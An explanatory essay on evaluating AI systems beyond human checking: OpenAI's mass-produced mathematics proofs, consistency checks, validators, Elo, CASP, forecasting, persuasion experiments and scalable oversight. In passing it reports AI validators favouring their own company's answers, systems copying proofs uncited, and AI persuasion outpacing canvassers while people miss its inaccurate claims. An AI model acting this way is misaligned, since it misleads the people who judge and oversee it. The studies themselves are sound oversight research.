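A correct proof may not be new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, and Weil deleted his post.

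GPT-5's search was still useful, because Bloom hadn't known about those papers. But the episode was evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature well, and people had taken it as evidence that it could solve open problems. Someone who knew the literature could correct the claim without finding a mistake in a proof.

Richard Schwartz adapted First Proof's problem 2 from a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years until he proved it. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that somebody who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Some copied his terminology and even his labels without citing his paper. Their solutions show that the systems can recognise a relevant argument and adapt it to a new problem, but not that they could have proved the original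 conjecture.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by searching the literature before the test, and AI systems can help with the search. First Proof dropped one candidate problem after a language model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. But a search can't prove that no earlier solution exists.

In September 2026, Epoch AI moved to unsolved problems with a set called FrontierMath Erdős. A test like this has no answer key that could leak or contain errors. But nobody knows whether a perfect score is possible, and evaluators must judge whether each claimed solution is correct and new.

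### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had been publishing solutions to open problems since the spring. In August it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results that it said had cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving.

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the next release, a much larger collection of results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

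Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. By their count, OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and a solution of special cases for another 27%. Headlines that said the model had solved 372 problems therefore overstated OpenAI's claim.

Leech and colleagues also found that 42% of the 372 main results, or about 156, had a complete machine-checked proof in Lean when they looked. They add that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Other accounts of how much OpenAI had formalised differ, partly because they count different things. Counting by manuscript means dividing by 722 instead of 372, and including partial formalisations gives a higher number. OpenAI also keeps adding Lean proofs, so the count depends on the date.

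OpenAI withdrew three papers within about a day because of a sign error, and had repaired 14 others by the time Leech and colleagues wrote. They consider repairs normal in research mathematics, which seems fair. But we can't calculate an error rate from the 17 faulty papers without knowing how many of the 722 papers anyone had read carefully.

Two of the results show how much the evidence varies in strength. One is a 199-page paper about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, is that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2. The paper claims to prove that none has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI published a Lean proof, and someone outside the company has repeated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Lean's standard definition of the zeta function,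 so there is little room for mistranslation.

The other is a 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed. If each of the three papers has a 90% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the main result has only a 73% chance of having a valid proof. Most of the risk is in the two supporting papers, which a referee who read only the 62 pages would not have checked.

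### Why 372 out of 4,000 isn't a success rate

The 9.3% figure (372 of 4,000) does not mean that the model solves about one open problem in eleven, for several reasons.

The 9.3% rate divides 372 families of results by 4,000 problems, but a family may not correspond to exactly one problem. Only about 234 of the families claim a full solution, and counting only those would give 5.9%. The rate could also be higher than 9.3%. Chip's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that staff chose the results that seemed most significant to them, so the model may have solved other problems that nobody thought worth publishing. A few results, including the one about the zeta function, didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so they shouldn't count towards that procedure's success rate.

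The rate also depends on which problems are included in the 4,000. Leech and colleagues report that the release claims to solve 90 problems from an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems, which would be 18%. They also mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. These figures could all be correct. Mathematicians have tried to solve some open problems for generations, while hardly anyone has tried others, so a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the list.

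*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) draws conjectures at random from recent preprints to avoid this. A model's success rate on a random sample estimates its success rate on the whole collection, but the model may do better or worse on the conjectures that matter most to the evaluator.

### What the failures would tell us

OpenAI deserves some credit for giving the number of problems, which it hadn't done in August. But it hasn't published the failed attempts, so outsiders can't tell what the model does when it can't solve a problem. It might report that it failed, or it might write a convincing but wrong proof.

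This affects how far we should trust the published proofs that Lean hasn't checked. Suppose the model wrote a confident proof for all 4,000 problems and only 500 were right. If reviewers caught 95% of the 3,500 wrong proofs, 175 would get through, and about 26% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If the model instead gave up on 3,400 problems and submitted 600 proofs, 500 of them right, the same reviewers would let five wrong proofs through, or about 1% of those they accepted. The accepted proofs might look the same to a reader in both cases. These numbers are invented, but the models that First Proof tried in February behaved rather like the model in the first case.

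The failures would also help set upper bounds on the model's abilities. If the model had failed on every problem in some area of geometry, that would be some evidence that it is weak there. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently distinguish an area where the model always failed from one where it was never tested.

The amount of computing used is also unclear. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each of the 4,000 problems took that long, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours for every family it released.

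None of this weakens the lower bound that a single correct, new proof sets on the model's ability. But an evaluator can't predict from that proof how the model will do on the next problem.

### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

The model had become famous in September for its work on a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI claimed that some flows don't, because a vortex can intensify until the equations break down. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours and took another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes and whose rules require a long review, said the problem had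 "apparently" been solved but that mathematicians still had to examine the proof.

A team led by the mathematician Anders Hansen then reported that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. The consequences depend on where they differ. If the formal theorem is weaker than the prize problem, or is about slightly different equations, Lean has checked the wrong statement and the paper's proof has to be judged without it. If the formal theorem is the right one and only the argument differs, the problem may well be solved, but by a different proof from the one in the paper. Referees who approved the paper because of the Lean check would then have approved an argument that no computer had checked.

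An evaluator who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs someone to compare the formal statement with the original problem. If mathematicians are going to learn from the paper or build on its methods, she also needs someone, perhaps someone else, to compare the formal proof with the paper.

A claimed proof for another Millennium problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, is 1,147 pages long and has not been released because a committee must check it first. A referee who read ten pages a day would need almost four months. A solution must construct a quantum theory with certain properties, not just answer yes or no, so the committee has to decide whether the steps are valid and whether the construction is what the problem requires.

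Holding a proof back protects the public from a premature claim, and it saves hundreds of mathematicians from interrupting their work to read a proof that a small group could have shown to be wrong. But everyone else then has to trust the committee. Even if the committee finds no error in 1,147 pages, outsiders will still want to check the proof themselves.

### Did the model do it alone?

Even a correct proof shows what an AI system can do only if the system produced it. First Proof could vouch for that because it ran the systems itself and published the logs, whereas OpenAI's readers mostly have to take the company's word for it.

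Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, said that people should treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. The same ten had summaries of the model's attempts. OpenAI called these summaries reasoning traces, but Leech and colleagues think that name is inaccurate.

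Prompts matter because a mathematician can put a lot of help into one, and a Lean certificate doesn't show how much. "Prove this conjecture" leaves all the work to the model, while "prove this conjecture by relating it to the following theorem" may give away the main idea.

Sutherland's test would be fairly cheap if OpenAI released the model. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result costs $100 to $1,000, so an outside group could rerun 50 problems for $5,000 to $50,000. The group would have to choose problems whose solutions weren't public when the model was trained, or it would be testing the model's memory.

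### Can anyone follow the proofs?

Some correct proofs are very hard to learn from. In the June batch, referees accepted two solutions to problem 6, but one referee said that ChatGPT's solution had the "conceptual underpinnings stripped out", and another found the technical arguments in UCLA's quite difficult to check line by line. Several solutions to geometric problems had no diagrams. The third batch had separate scores for exposition and correctness, and even ProofCouncil, which solved nine problems, got a negative average score for exposition on about a third of its answers.

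A badly written proof takes longer to check, and referees' time is already scarce, so the quality of the writing may matter even to a safety evaluator who only wants to know what a system can do. First Proof needed 30 experts to grade 39 solutions of at most 12 pages. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 555 experts, and some manuscripts are far longer than 12 pages.

### The dispute over publishing

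OpenAI has some good reasons for testing its models this way and publishing what they find. It said in February that research problems test things that benchmarks miss, such as sustaining a long argument and surviving expert criticism. By October, its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the model's rapid progress surprised the company's own mathematicians, and that they discussed how to inform the field so that it could prepare. If OpenAI had kept hundreds of solutions secret, mathematicians might have spent years on problems that were already solved.

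OpenAI also asked for advice. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group, based at the Institute for Advanced Study, had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid turning discoveries into marketing. OpenAI published quickly and included Lean proofs, average computing costs and a public record of corrections. It has also promised to pay for workshops to study the results.

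Some mathematicians object that a closed model makes the results hard to assess and raises questions about who should get credit. They also worry that checking the proofs may take people far longer than the model took to write them. If so, OpenAI gets the publicity at once and leaves most of the work to others. Engadget described the results as "confirmed" by the advisory group, but the group said its involvement wasn't an endorsement. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group regards publication as the start of the process of people coming to understand the work.

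OpenAI says it is working on how to release the model responsibly, because abilities like these could have uses well beyond mathematics. That is a reasonable ground for OpenAI to keep the model private for a while, particularly after its agents' behaviour in the summer. It is a weaker reason to withhold the other prompts and the list of problems the model failed to solve, since OpenAI could publish both without giving anyone access to the model. Outsiders could then begin to work out how often the model succeeds.

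## What can be measured when no one has the answer?

With enough time, mathematicians can check a proof they couldn't have found. But if a chess engine gives White a 62% chance of winning from some position, nobody can check that number. If an AI system gives a 70% chance of a recession next year, nobody can check that now either. An evaluator can still look for contradictions between a system's answers, have it compete against other systems, or wait to see what happens.

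### Answers that contradict each other

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a way to find mistakes in systems that may be better than any human. A consistency check tests whether a system's answers obey a rule that correct answers must obey, which evaluators can do without knowing the correct answers. For example, if a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives only a 40% chance of getting through, at least one of its answers is wrong, though we can't tell which.

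The first tests used chess, where engines were already far better than people. Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine, rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The rating shouldn't change when the board is turned by 90 degrees, provided there are no pawns and nobody can castle, because the turn makes no difference to the game. It also shouldn't change when a player makes the only legal move.

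Leela nearly always passed. Turning or mirroring the board changed its rating by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% of 200,000 randomly generated positions. But some of its failures were very large. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

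Failures this rare are hard to find by random sampling. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large failures by using a program to search for troublesome positions. Evaluators of stronger systems will probably need similar searches.

Language models contradicted themselves much more often when they made forecasts. In 10.9% of cases, GPT-4 gave an event and its negation probabilities that added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2, when they should total 1. On a harder check, based on Bayes' rule, it had large violations 58.8% of the time. It also sometimes predicted that sporting records would get worse over the years, which can't happen. Randomness in the model's answers explained less than a fifth of the large violations on the one check where the researchers measured it.

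They also tested legal decisions, where people often disagree about the right answer. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after changing the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. A person can see that something is wrong with these decisions without having a view about who deserves bail.

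### How much error a contradiction proves

Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions, each with one right answer, and disagree on 30 of them. At least one system must be wrong each time they disagree, so they have given at least 30 wrong answers between them, or 15 each on average. In general, if they disagree on a fraction d of the questions, and their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d, so their average error rate is at least d/2.

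One system might have made all 30 mistakes and the other none. The same reasoning applies to repeated runs of one system. If it answers a question ten times and gives one answer six times, another three times and a third once, at least four of the ten runs were wrong.

A similar bound holds for probabilities. Suppose a system gives an event a 70% chance and its negation a 60% chance, which add up to 1.3. Let t be the probability that a perfect forecaster with the same information would give the event. If the system's two probabilities are p and q, then

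|p − t| + |q − (1 − t)| ≥ |p + q − 1| = 0.3.

So the two forecasts together are off by at least 0.3. If t is 70%, all of the error is in the second forecast. If t is 55%, each forecast is off by 0.15. The total error could also be much larger, for example if t is 5%.

These bounds limit how accurate the answers could have been, which is useful when nobody can mark them. They don't limit what the system could do with a better prompt or more computing time. Leela could contradict itself and still beat every human, so the bounds are also a poor measure of how good a system is overall.

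### Why passing proves little

Two systems can agree on every answer and both be wrong every time, in which case d/2 is zero. A single system can also be consistent but wrong. If it gives an event a 90% chance and its negation a 10% chance, it passes the consistency check even if the event is almost impossible.

In an even simpler example from chess, a program that judged positions only by counting the pieces would always pass the test of turning the board, because turning it doesn't change the number of pieces. Leela sometimes fails this test but would easily beat that program.

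Still, consistency might be a useful sign of accuracy if better forecasters tend to be more consistent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this with ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measuring inconsistency by how much money someone could make from it without risk. For example, if a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and the same for the Republicans. Anyone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

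They compared these measures with the forecasters' Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

How well consistency predicted accuracy depended heavily on the check. One check asks whether the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q given P, equals the chance of both. On questions from forecasting websites, inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so more consistent forecasters strongly tended to be more accurate. The simple negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions written from news articles, where forecasters that did better on negation tended slightly to be less accurate.

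I wouldn't rely much on the 0.92. Paleka and colleagues tested a small range of models, and they say that part of the correlation may exist because better models are both more accurate and more consistent. They also note that a forecaster can pass three of the ten checks by answering 50% to everything. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent on one check, neither its accuracy nor its results on other checks reliably improved.

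Newer models still give inconsistent forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities it gives an event and the event's negation should add up to 1, but the average squared gap between their sum and 1 was 0.047, the same as if every pair added up to about 1.22 or 0.78.

They then trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's reasoning on related questions and revise its forecasts. This reduced the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the evidence in the reasoning. A language model without this training removed every inconsistency they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse, so an evaluator who looked only at consistency would have preferred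 the less accurate forecaster.

### An index of expertise

Psychologists had the same difficulty evaluating human experts. If a gold standard exists, you can see whose judgments come closest to it. But *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that such standards are seldom available in the fields where experts work, which is why people need experts.

In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), the psychologists Weiss and Shanteau argue that an expert must at least discriminate between different cases and treat similar cases alike. Their index combines the two:

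index = discrimination / inconsistency.

Suppose two doctors each estimate three patients' chances of heart failure, and see every case twice without realising it. We can measure a doctor's discrimination by the variance of their average estimates for the three patients, and their inconsistency by the variance between their two estimates for the same patient, averaged across the three patients.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
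|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Jones | 10%, 20% | 45%, 55% | 80%, 90% | 1,225 | 50 | 24.5 |
| Dr Smith | 30%, 50% | 40%, 60% | 50%, 70% | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

Dr Jones does far better, and we didn't need to know which patients had heart failure. The index is also harder to game than a consistency check alone, because a doctor who said 50% for everybody would show no discrimination.

However, a doctor who judged heart failure only by the patient's height could score even higher than Dr Jones, because she would give tall and short patients very different estimates and never contradict herself. Weiss and Shanteau call discrimination and consistency necessary for expertise, and this example shows why they aren't sufficient. The index did distinguish experts from non-experts in their two studies, but few of the participants were likely to be relying on something as irrelevant as height.

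An AI system can more easily get a high index by accident. Many programs give exactly the same output for the same input, so their inconsistency is zero and the index has no upper limit. An evaluator would have to reword each case to learn anything, and then check that the new wording didn't change the case's meaning.

### Screening answers to unsolved questions

An evaluator can also look for faults in a single answer. Nie and colleagues did this in UQ, their test of 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange. They used language models as "validators", mainly to rule out bad answers before people spend time on them. A validator might check the facts and the logic, or infer the question from the answer and compare it with the real one. The strictest validators repeat such checks and accept an answer only if it passes every one.

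Nobody could measure how well the validators worked on unsolved questions, so Nie and colleagues tested them on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key that the validators couldn't see. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that the validator accepted. The first row shows the scores an evaluator would get by rejecting every answer.

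| Validator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every answer | 87% | None accepted | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, repeated checks in three stages | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |

The best validator's accuracy was 85.4%, slightly worse than it would have been if the validator had rejected every answer. The percentages imply that 65 of the 500 answers were right. This validator accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were right, and rejected the other 49 right answers.

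The validator was still useful as a filter. Only 13% of all the answers were right, compared with 40% of those it accepted, so a human reviewer who checked only the accepted answers would find right ones about three times as often. But it rejected three quarters of the right answers, so it can't support an upper bound on what a system can do.

Validators were also poor at ranking systems. With simple prompts, models tended to overrate their own answers and those of other models from the same company. Four of the five models tested ranked first under at least one validator. Repeating the checks removed most of this bias, but an evaluator with unsolved questions has no answer key to check whether a ranking has become reliable.

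A validator accepted at least one model's answer to 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. People were able to check answers to 91 of those and found correct ones for ten, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited papers that don't exist, which the validator didn't detect.

The ten correct answers are a lower bound on what these 2025 models could do together. Ten out of 91 shouldn't be read as the true rate, because wrong answers are more easily shown to be wrong than right answers are shown to be right, and so were more likely to be among those people checked. Human checking also ranked the models differently from the validator. The validator accepted 44 answers from o3 and 25 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but people confirmed only one of the 25 they checked from o3 and three of the ten from Gemini.

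### How chess engines get their ratings

In chess, an evaluator can avoid judging answers altogether by having the systems play each other. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns the results into ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. A player rated 400 points above another should score 10/11, or about 91%. After a game in which A scores S_A, A's new rating is

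R_A + K(S_A − E_A),

where K is a constant that sets how quickly ratings change. Beating a much weaker player barely raises a rating, because the expected score was already close to 1.

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any human, 2882, in 2014. The best engines are rated around 3600 on computer-chess lists. Engines and people mostly play in separate pools, so the two numbers aren't exactly comparable. If they were, Carlsen at his best would score fewer than two points in 100 games against one of these engines.

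That rating comes from a chain of games between engines. No human could have assigned it by grading the engine's moves. If engine B is rated 200 points above engine A, and engine C is rated 200 points above B, the formula predicts that C would score 91% against A, even if the two had never played each other. The evaluator has to know the rules of chess but doesn't have to understand why C's moves are good.

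A rating only compares a player with other players, so it doesn't measure how far the best engine is from perfect play. It can also hide specific weaknesses. Fluri and colleagues note that people have used simple strategies to beat programs for the board game Go that play far above human level against ordinary opponents. The strategies were designed against those programs.

### Fields without a contest

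In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines evaluating chess programs, starting in 1970, by having grandmasters grade their moves. This would have worked well for decades, but by the late 1990s it would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won. Ten years later, the grades would have been useless. Chess programs could still be evaluated, but only because they could play each other.

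Manheim argues that most fields have no such contest, and that we usually grade AI systems by comparing them with people. The closer a system gets to the best human performance, the less we can learn from these comparisons. Once it is better than the people who set the standard, we may count its improvements as mistakes. He makes an exception for mathematics, because we can check proofs.

He also points out that measuring something real doesn't always solve the problem. We can count accidents and find that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver. But if we never let the car go faster than the speed limit, we won't find out whether it would still be safer at twice the speed. The test gives us only a lower bound on the car's ability.

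I think he is right about most professional work, but evaluators could set up more contests. For example, they could have one AI system attack a computer network while another defends it, or compare two trading programs by their profits. Something other than an expert's opinion has to decide who wins. An essay competition wouldn't help, because a judge would still have to recognise the better essay.

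### Blind prediction

In some fields, the correct answer exists or will exist, and the evaluator only has to record the system's answer before anyone reveals the correct one. Biologists have tested predictions of protein shapes this way since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which can take a laboratory months or years to determine by experiment.

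Every two years, a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) collects proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured or will soon measure, but haven't published. Teams receive each protein's amino acid sequence and predict its shape. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. The assessors don't have to know how to predict a shape, and no system can have memorised the answer.

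In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 got a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the main measure of how closely predicted positions match measured ones. Researchers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experiment. CASP has since added harder problems, including RNA molecules. Experiments have errors too, so when a very good prediction differs slightly from the measurement, the prediction may be closer to the truth. Errors in CASP's answer key can therefore limit how high a score an evaluator can interpret.

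### Forecasting the future

Forecasting tournaments work in the same way, except that the answer doesn't exist yet. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the Brier score to grade language models' forecasts because it rewards honesty. If the true probability is t and the forecast is f, the expected score is

(f − t)² + t(1 − t).

A forecaster does best by reporting an event's true probability, t. Even then, the forecaster's expected Brier score is t(1 − t), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance. Nobody knows t for a real event, so an evaluator can't tell how much of a bad score comes from bad forecasting and how much from unpredictable questions.

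This makes it hard to compare scores from different tests. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Brier scores from a benchmark published in 2024: 0.096 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), 0.121 for the general public, and 0.122 to 0.136 for leading language models. In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported 0.152 for their GPT-5.1 forecaster and 0.138 after correcting its inconsistencies. These higher (worse) scores don't mean that AI forecasting has declined since 2024, because the GPT-5.1 forecaster was tested on different questions, from May to July 2026.

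Yuan and colleagues describe AI forecasting systems as now competitive with expert human forecasters. To show that a system was better than the experts, an evaluator would need both to answer the same large set of questions. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's expected score is better by only 0.01. The evaluator would need about 340 independent events for that expected difference to be twice its standard error. Twenty questions about the same election wouldn't count as 20 independent events.

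Long-range forecasts take too long to test this way, so Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions with answers due by 2028 and made 3,000 consistency checks from them. An evaluator can run the checks now and find out in 2028 whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

A forecast can also change what happens. If a trusted system gives a bank an 80% chance of failing, its customers may take their money out and cause the failure. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't account for this. Comparing the forecast with the outcome doesn't fully account for it either, since a forecast that caused the failure would look accurate even if the bank had been sound.

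### Counting donations

Anyone can measure persuasion by counting the money it raises, even if experts disagree about which argument is better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers whose company had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Each participant had a text conversation with Claude, a canvasser or, in the control group, an AI that talked about something else, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

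Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The abstract describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is quite uncertain because the 95% interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, at 14.7p with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

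Asking people to judge the conversations would have been a poor substitute. In the three experiments on political opinions, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Persuasiveness is therefore a bad measure of whether a system is right, and these results are a reason to worry about human judges who have to decide that from a conversation.

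The conditions of the contest also affected the result. On political opinions, the AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, even after they had practised against it. But its advantage over them disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages about as long as a debater's, sent about as slowly. Both results are fair, but the one without limits is more relevant to concerns about AI-run campaigns, since no campaign would slow the AI down.

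The donation experiment gives a lower bound for short text conversations with strangers who had joined a paid study. Canvassers might do better face to face, and the AI might do better with a different strategy from the one it was told to use. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new chance to donate and couldn't detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

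### The cancer that no doctor can see

Manheim gives an example where the outcome is available but an evaluator might never look at it. Suppose an AI system finds cancers that no doctor can see on the scans. If doctors wrote the answer key, they marked those patients as healthy, so the system loses a point for each of these cancers it finds.

Suppose doctors have called 1,000 scans clear and the system flags 40 of them, all of which count as false alarms under the answer key. A year later, doctors can diagnose cancer in 20 of those 40 patients (50%), compared with ten of the other 960 (about 1%). The system evidently detected something the doctors had missed. The other 20 flags may have been false alarms, or those patients may have tumours that need more than a year to become visible.

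The evaluator would have to follow both groups equally carefully, because doctors who knew which patients the system had flagged might examine them more often and find more cancers for that reason alone. She would also need to check whether finding these cancers earlier helped anyone, since some tumours grow so slowly that they never cause harm.

Manheim doubts that anyone would bother to follow the patients up. This may be too pessimistic, because an evaluator could run the system on scans from five years ago, provided it hadn't seen them in training, and look up what happened to the patients. But old records can't settle his other medical example. In that one, the system recommends a drug that every doctor would reject, so none of the patients in the records will have taken it.

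## Can weaker judges assess stronger systems with AI help?

If an AI system recommends a drug that every doctor would reject, an evaluator could ask a second system to look for mistakes in the recommendation, or have two systems argue about it in front of her. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight and hope they will let people judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do.

It is hard to tell whether the help works, though, because when the right answer is unknown, nobody can check whether the evaluator got closer to it.

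### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested practising on tasks where some people do know the answers. Researchers pick a task on which a model could do better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts, so its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. The less capable group tries to get good answers from the model, using any help except the experts'. The experts then score the answers.

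Cotra's main example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI model trained on a great deal of text about medicine, much of it wrong. Cotra asked whether people with no medical training, and no help from a doctor, could get it to give the best advice it was capable of. If so, their method might also work when no doctor knows more than the model.

A commenter on Cotra's post thought people had faced this problem for centuries without solving it. For example, a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but doesn't know the law relies on a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what she wants. The commenter expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better contract than the two could together.

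*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports a small version of the experiment, using a chat assistant from Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from specialised exams, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to look at. They could ask the assistant anything. The researchers scored the answers with existing answer keys instead of bringing in experts.

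| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. Some asked it about each of the four options in a fresh conversation and looked for contradictions. Others asked it for a quotation from the story, then searched the story for it.

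The table leaves out one of the five participants in each group. Without help, one of them scored 84% on the exam questions and the other scored 89% on the story questions, both better than the assistant. Excluding them made sense because the experiment needed judges who knew less than the model, but Bowman and colleagues admit that this makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help.

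The participants' confidence is more worrying. On the exam questions, it rose from 54% to 80% when they had the assistant. On 84 questions, their combined vote was as confident as the scale allowed (99%), but only 81% of those answers were right. An evaluator with no answer key would have had little reason to recheck the roughly 16 wrong ones.

Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software, with users who can't fully describe what they want or reliably check the result. An expert compares the final document with what the users intended.

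### Dividing up the judging

An evaluator can divide the judging of a task into steps, much as milestones divide the task itself. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) did this for summaries of whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A person would normally have to read the book to judge such a summary, which the researchers estimate makes each judgment over 50 times as expensive.

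Researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise a book one short passage at a time. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, typically 10 to 13 together, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book. People judged one step at a time by reading a passage, or a group of lower-level summaries, and choosing the better of two summaries of it. If a fact in the final summary looked wrong, they could trace it back to the original text.

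The summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books, but often left out important details or missed the broader context. For example, in one version's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, two of the eight sentences are about a woman called Laura who has cancer, and none mentions him winning an election.

A newer model would presumably do better, but one weakness of the method might remain. In a detective novel, the clue that identifies the murderer may look trivial in chapter three. A good summary of chapter three would omit it, and a careful judge who had read only that chapter would approve the summary. The clue would then be missing when the model summarises the whole book. Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier passages as context, but this doesn't help with a detail that becomes important later. They also say it is an open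 question how many natural tasks people can divide up like this.

### Critics

A critic model searches another model's answer for flaws, so the evaluator only has to decide whether the flaws it points out are real. Bowman and colleagues describe a family of methods in which people use a critic's help to train the answering model, and train the critic in the same way.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people checked facts in the output of AI systems more accurately with help from an AI assistant. But they relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and were better at judging when to trust it when it displayed only search results and evidence. Displaying the evidence is useful for an evaluator who can understand it but would have taken too long to find it. If she can't understand it, she has only the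 verdict and explanation to go on.

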